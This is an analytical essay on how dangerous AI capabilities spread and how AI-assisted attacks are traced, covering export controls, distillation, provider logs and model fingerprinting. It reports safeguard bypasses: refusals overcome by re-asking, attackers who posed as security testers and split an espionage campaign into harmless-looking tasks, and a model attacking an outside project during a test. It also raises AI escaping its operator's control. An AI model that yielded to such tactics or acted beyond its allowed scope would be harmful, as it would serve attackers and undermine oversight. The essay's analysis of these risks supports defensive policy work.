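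Defenders can use the delay to repair their systems with the best closed models. Once the weights are public, nobody can take the ability back, and AISI notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past most of the refusals by asking again. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Open weights also let hospitals keep their data private and let safety researchers study the models.

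### What a million-dollar result costs later

Running costs also fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 13-fold a year, about four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing. For example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

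If a result costs $1 million today and the price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost about $5,900 in two years ($1 million ÷ 13²). A separate study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), finds a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

| Yearly fall in price | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $1,000,000 | $77,000 | $5,900 | $460 |
| 10-fold | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
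| 5-fold | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a result that only a company or a state can afford would be affordable for an individual in a few years. The 13-fold average may understate the fall for new abilities. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a given score, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. If the rate slows steadily between the two, prices fall about 350-fold over the two years, and the $1 million result would then cost about $2,900.

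These prices are for benchmark questions, and real projects will probably get cheaper more slowly. Open-ended tasks involve failed attempts and human checking, and biological ones also involve laboratory work that AI doesn't make 13 times cheaper. Some of the measured fall in price may come from companies cutting their profit margins or selling at a loss, neither of which reduces the number of chips a task needs.

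Falling prices also weaken the argument from scarce chips. If the number of chips needed for a task fell as fast as the price, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could match the rival's current use of a given capability about 11 months later. In practice it would take longer, because part of the saving comes from newer chips that the country may not be able to buy. By then its rival would have better models, so chip controls could preserve a lead even though they couldn't keep any particular ability out of reach.

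### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also catch up by distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers without obtaining the weights. The answers are useful because they contain step-by-step reasoning that the weaker model would rarely find by itself.

A developer with a decent model can add a particular skill using very little compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about seven chip-hours, and cost roughly $20. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Alibaba had already spent far more compute on the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can build a strong model from scratch at that price.

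In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, the collection would have cost about $480,000, far less than training a frontier model. Outsiders can't tell how much distillation contributed to these companies' later models, which also reflect their own research. Developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding a model's full reasoning, but they can't prevent it entirely while they sell answers to the public. Distillers therefore don't need the inside access that Khan needed to copy centrifuge designs.

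### Export limits on a model

The United States has tried to control exports of model weights as well as chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted who could use the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it. Under export law, giving a foreign national access inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered foreign employees of American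 customers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time. Officials had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. The company trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

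The episode shows that export controls on a hosted model can take effect within hours, which was never possible with centrifuge drawings. It also illustrates Horowitz and Kahn's objection, since the order did not affect a Chinese model with the disputed ability. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. Such controls make more sense for an ability that no other available model has, and the lag figures suggest that they would then gain several months to a year. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

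### Findings that are themselves dangerous

Sometimes the dangerous know-how is a single result that an AI model has found. Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a faster solution is itself a means of attack. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected.

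OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government first about the encryption flaws their models found, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and won't publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They have also restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Outsiders have had trouble judging the danger. In a notice quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but a statement it issued with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat.

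A company that found a new way to build a nuclear weapon would have little choice under American law but to keep it secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information from someone else.

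No such law covers mathematics. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's patent application for an encryption device, but withdrew it after protests. From 1981 researchers could send the agency their papers for comment before publication and were free to ignore its comments. The December 2026 arrangement was also voluntary, as far as anyone has disclosed, so it depended on two companies choosing to cooperate.

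Secrecy in cryptography has sometimes lasted for years. Clifford Cocks, a British government mathematician, devised the encryption method now called RSA in 1973, and academics in the United States independently found and published it in 1977. IBM and the NSA knew about a powerful code-breaking technique by 1974, but outsiders didn't publish it until about 1990. The new findings will probably stay secret for a much shorter time. Two companies made their findings independently within a few months of each other, and open-weight models may be able to make similar ones within a year or so. The announcement could also speed up rediscovery, because other researchers now know there is something to find.

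Scientists made the opposite choice with the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people. They published its complete genome in 2005, after a US advisory board had approved the accompanying research. Critics called it a recipe for a weapon, while supporters replied that researchers needed it to prepare vaccines and recognise dangerous new strains. The supporters' argument is weaker for cryptography, because defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, while vaccine developers need to know something about the virus. Withholding the attack methods therefore seems right until the switch is well advanced, though it prevents independent experts from checking which systems need attention first. Withholding them also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

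Supplier controls carry over to the chips needed to train a frontier AI model or run one on a large scale, but not to weights that anyone can download. Dangerous knowledge becomes easier to acquire over time, and withholding a model or a finding will probably delay its spread by months or perhaps a year.

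## Tracing an attack to its source: nuclear forensics, the anthrax letters and AI misuse

When a dangerous method can spread within months, more people can use it, and governments depend more on finding out afterwards who did. A state that threatens to retaliate needs to know who attacked it, a victim needs to know whom to sue, and engineers need to know how an accident happened to prevent another. These purposes require different degrees of certainty. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, and an engineer can fix a suspected fault without proving that it caused the accident.

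### What nuclear material reveals

Nuclear material carries traces of how it was made. Many are isotopes, versions of an element whose atoms differ in weight. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, so the ratio of the two shows roughly how long the fuel stayed inside. Weapons makers remove the fuel early, before the share of plutonium-240 exceeds about 7 per cent.

Investigators can also estimate when plutonium was last purified. Purification removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays into it with a half-life of 14.3 years. If a seized sample has one atom of americium-241 for every two of plutonium-241, a third of the plutonium-241 has decayed, so the sample was last purified about 8.4 years earlier.

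Impurities from the ore or the processing can narrow the search further, but they don't always identify the source. In 1999 Bulgarian customs officers found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a car. An American laboratory determined that the uranium had spent time in a reactor and had been purified in 1993. The scientists even analysed the wax and paper in the packaging but couldn't establish which plant the uranium came from.

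Investigators need samples or records from a source to compare with the material they are tracing, but governments keep the details of their weapons material secret. In 2005 American officials said that uranium Libya had bought through the Khan network almost certainly came from North Korea. They had no North Korean uranium to compare it with and relied largely on ruling out other countries, so some experts thought it could still have come from Pakistan.

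After a nuclear explosion, investigators can collect debris and use its mixture of leftover fuel and fission products to determine whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium and how efficiently it worked. In September 1949 an American plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and chemists concluded that someone had tested a plutonium bomb a few days before. Only the Soviet Union could plausibly have done so. With nine nuclear states and the possibility of theft, the same evidence would be less conclusive today about who was responsible.

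If terrorists stole plutonium and used it in a bomb, investigators might be able to use the debris to identify the reactor that produced it, but not the thieves. That would still be useful, because a government that expects others to trace its material has a reason to guard it well.

### The flask behind the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The FBI soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, but many laboratories worked with it.

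A better clue came when microbiologists grew the spores on plates and found that a few colonies differed from the rest in colour or texture. Geneticists found the mutations responsible and developed tests for four of them. One such mutation might arise independently in several laboratories, but the same mixture of four is much less likely to. The FBI collected more than 1,000 Ames samples from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Eight tested positive for all four mutations, and records linked all eight to a single flask, RMR-1029, which the microbiologist Bruce Ivins kept at an Army laboratory in Maryland.

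The flask narrowed the search to the more than 100 people who had had access to it or to spores grown from it. To single out Ivins, the FBI relied on ordinary police work, such as checking records of his late nights in the laboratory. Such work had already gone badly wrong in 2002, when the attorney general publicly named another scientist, Steven Hatfill, as a "person of interest". The government settled Hatfill's lawsuit in 2008 for $5.8 million. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

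The FBI then asked the National Research Council to review the science. Its committee agreed about the Ames strain but found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitely establish the source, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Good Morning America reported that the committee thought the flask was not the immediate source, because someone must have grown the spores at least once more, and that the data did not rule out other sources. When laboratories repeatedly tested material from RMR-1029 itself, only about half the samples were positive for all four mutations, so another laboratory could have held the same mixture and tested negative.

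None of this cleared Ivins. The committee's chair called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The genetic analysis narrowed thousands of possible suspects to a list short enough for detectives to investigate, as good forensic science often does. It took seven years, even in a country where the FBI could demand samples and question anyone it wanted to.

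### COVID-19 and the state of biological attribution

The FBI knew that the anthrax letters were a crime, but investigators of COVID-19 still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Many of the first known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and Wuhan also has a leading laboratory for research on related coronaviruses. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or shown that the laboratory held the virus before the outbreak.

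In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for Covid-19. It couldn't rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied information the group had requested. In 2023 four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards an animal origin with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Energy Department did so with low confidence. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, also with low confidence. Intelligence agencies use that label when their information is thin or doubtful.

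The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19, a firmer position than the intelligence agencies' own confidence levels support. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence accused the government's former chief infectious disease expert of steering the agencies away from that theory (Washington Examiner, *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*). In November a retired CIA officer disputed her office's claim that it couldn't release more records, according to Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026), published by a campaign group that has long sought those records. Releasing them might show how the agencies reasoned, but it can't replace samples from late 2019 that nobody collected or that China never shared.

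Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that to attribute an outbreak, investigators need early samples, knowledge of how it spread, and reference data to tell whether someone engineered the pathogen. The last of these has improved most. Laboratories have habits in how they join pieces of DNA, and software can learn to recognise them. In a 2020 competition, a program choosing from more than 1,000 laboratories picked the correct one for 81.9 per cent of engineered plasmids, which are small rings of bacterial DNA.

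The program would probably be less accurate after an attack, because it can identify only laboratories whose work is in its training data, and those that handle the most dangerous pathogens mostly don't deposit their designs in public collections. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that a system for such laboratories would need 10 to 100 times as much data. They also don't know whether AI will help attackers hide these habits. Their survey of American capabilities in August 2026 is discouraging.

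| What investigators have to do | American capability |
|---|---|
| Detect known agents in people, animals, sewage or air | Exists in fragments, with too little money |
| Recognise signs of laboratory or AI design | Early research |
| Notice a signature that matches no known pathogen | Does not exist nationally |
| Quickly combine health, police and intelligence data | Does not exist |
| Get data and samples from other countries | Getting worse quickly |

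The last row reflects the United States' withdrawal from the World Health Organization and its recall of health staff from abroad. In 2025, the US health department also withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, much of it for disease monitoring, though a court has protected the states that sued. The United Nations can send investigators to the site of a suspected biological attack, but it has never done so.

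### What a provider's logs can show

Investigators tracing an attack that may have involved AI need to establish whether it did, which model was involved, who ran the model and who built it. If the model ran on its developer's own servers, they may be able to establish all four from the developer's logs.

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and warning victims.

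Anthropic also estimated from the logs that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person could type. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

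Anthropic took ten days and the FBI took seven years, but Anthropic had an advantage the FBI lacked because the suspects had typed their instructions into its own product. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". That claim is harder to assess because Anthropic's report doesn't give the evidence linking the group to the Chinese state.

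AI companies can sometimes identify individuals from their logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group in the Chinese city of Changsha that targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking. In another case, a team that built software for attack drones said it had money from Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic couldn't verify that and judged the team to be freelancers. In most cases companies learn far less about the user, because they can close an account without knowing its owner's name. Anthropic closed 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026.

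Attackers can mislead a provider about who they are in several ways. One politically motivated hacker attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The logs then identify the customer whose key was stolen. Resellers cause a similar problem because a dozen unrelated people may share one account. One platform served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and it went through a service that keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic and its partners shut down the platform's access in May 2026, but its operator was back within days.

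A complex attack on many victims used to suggest a government, because few others had the staff to carry one out. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is responsible, since individuals using AI have run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

Even users may be wrong about which model they are using. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In a different fraud, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly supplied another company's model. If customers in either case had used the model to cause harm and then honestly told investigators which model they thought it was, the investigators would have gone to the wrong developer.

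The targets of AI misuse often don't know that AI is involved. In April 2026 a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio also used about one real person for every three invented ones, to make video calls. Users could not tell the real people from the invented ones, but Anthropic could see the pattern across millions of messages.

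### Identifying a model without logs

When no provider has logs, investigators can try to identify the model from its behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts that make a given model strongly prefer one word over another. They then give the same prompts to a suspect model and count how often it has the same preference. Suppose there are 100 prompts and an unrelated model would agree on each with a probability of one half. The chance of 80 or more agreements would be less than one in a billion. (Real models learn from similar text, so unrelated ones agree more often than coin tosses would, and researchers have to measure how much.)

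Hu and colleagues tested the method on five original models and about 700 versions that developers had trained further or compressed. It recognised most of these versions and rarely matched an unrelated model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal patterns behind a model's refusals and reports high accuracy on 76 derived models.

Methods like the second work best with access to the weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites tests in which methods using only a model's answers were clearly less reliable, because answers vary between attempts. *Stemma* (2026) reduces that variation by sorting the answers into a fixed set of choices, and reports more consistent results than earlier methods across different kinds of alteration.

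A test that wrongly matches one unrelated model in 1,000 is very good for checking one suspected model, but using it to search 5,000 models on a public website would produce about five false matches alongside the true one.

The bigger limitation is that all these tests require investigators to query the suspect model or examine its weights, and after an attack they may have only an email or a piece of malicious code. DNA attribution, by contrast, works on what the attacker leaves behind. Model fingerprinting is therefore better suited to disputes over copying, or to computers the police have already seized, than to the first days of an investigation. The published tests also mostly concern ordinary alterations, and someone who wanted to avoid identification could try to remove the fingerprint with further training.

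A match is less useful when more people have the weights. If investigators find that an attacker used a popular open-weight model, they have learned about as much as the FBI did when it identified the Ames strain. They know who built the model, but anyone could have downloaded it, and the developer has no logs of what people do with their copies. If someone removed the safeguards after release, that person may share responsibility but may be anonymous.

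A match with weights stolen from a developer would be more like finding the flask. It would show that a theft had occurred, and the developer's access records could give police a list of suspects. Developers could make tracing easier by making tiny, harmless changes to the weights that differ in each authorised copy. Biologists already mark engineered DNA in a similar way. The mark would identify the copy that leaked but not necessarily the attacker, because the thief could have sold it several times before the attack.

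### Whether the threat of retaliation still deters

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that attribution deters attacks if potential attackers believe it works. They advise the United States to advertise its ability to trace attacks as well as improve it. Even a government that thinks it would probably get away with an attack may hold back if it risks heavy sanctions.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) uses a mathematical model to analyse a less obvious danger of being unsure who attacked. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it attracts more suspicion. The others then look less suspect, which encourages them to attack too.

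Suppose only countries A and B could have attacked, the evidence points to the right one 80 per cent of the time, and the victim retaliates only if it is at least 75 per cent sure. If A and B attack equally often, evidence against B makes the victim 80 per cent sure, which is enough to retaliate. Now suppose A carries out four attacks for each one by B. In 100 attacks, the evidence correctly points to B in 16 of B's 20 attacks and wrongly points to B in 16 of A's 80. Evidence against B now makes the victim only 50 per cent sure, so B can attack without facing retaliation.

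AI seems likely to make this problem worse by increasing the number of possible suspects. Better detection alone may not help, because in the model of Baliga and colleagues, detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken deterrence.

Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that the attribution problem is exaggerated, because an attacker who wants concessions has to make a demand, and the demand reveals a good deal about who the attacker is. This is a strong argument about blackmail between states, but it doesn't help with spying, where the attacker wants to go unnoticed, or with a terrorist who wants only to kill people.

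Slow attribution weakens deterrence but doesn't destroy it. In 1988, a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Prosecutors charged two Libyans three years later, the UN imposed sanctions in 1992, and in 2003 Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion. A state will still exist to be punished after 15 years, but a small group may not, and an AI system could carry out many more attacks while investigators work on the first. Weak political resolve can also delay a response. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that deterring cyberattacks depends mainly on political resolve, since companies can help identify an attacker but only governments can impose sanctions.

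Retaliation makes much less sense if an AI system acted against its operator's wishes, because no threat could have deterred an attack that nobody ordered. The victim may not know whether anyone ordered it. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* describes a 2008 case in which a computer worm reached American war plans. Many people suspected Russian intelligence, but others thought the worm was so crude that it might have got there by accident. A government whose AI system had escaped its control would have trouble proving it, and a government that had ordered an attack could claim to have lost control. Complete logs could help distinguish the two cases, as they did when a model attacked an outside software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test. But the institute published its findings voluntarily, and a hostile government would probably keep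 its logs secret.

Liability is better suited to accidents because it doesn't depend on intent. Since the 1960s, international conventions have made the operator of a nuclear plant liable for almost any accident there, whoever was at fault. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss a similar rule for some high-risk AI systems and compare them to wild animals, whose keepers may have to pay for injuries even if they took reasonable care. Such a rule would give operators a reason to supervise their systems closely. A court would still have to establish whose model it was, but not why it behaved as it did. But heavy penalties encourage people to hide accidents, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, so the rule would work better if operators who reported promptly paid less.

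Attribution carries over to AI when a provider hosts the model, keeps logs and knows its customers, and it can then be much faster than it was for the anthrax letters. It mostly fails for models that people run on their own computers. Even perfect attribution could not deter an attack that no person chose to make.
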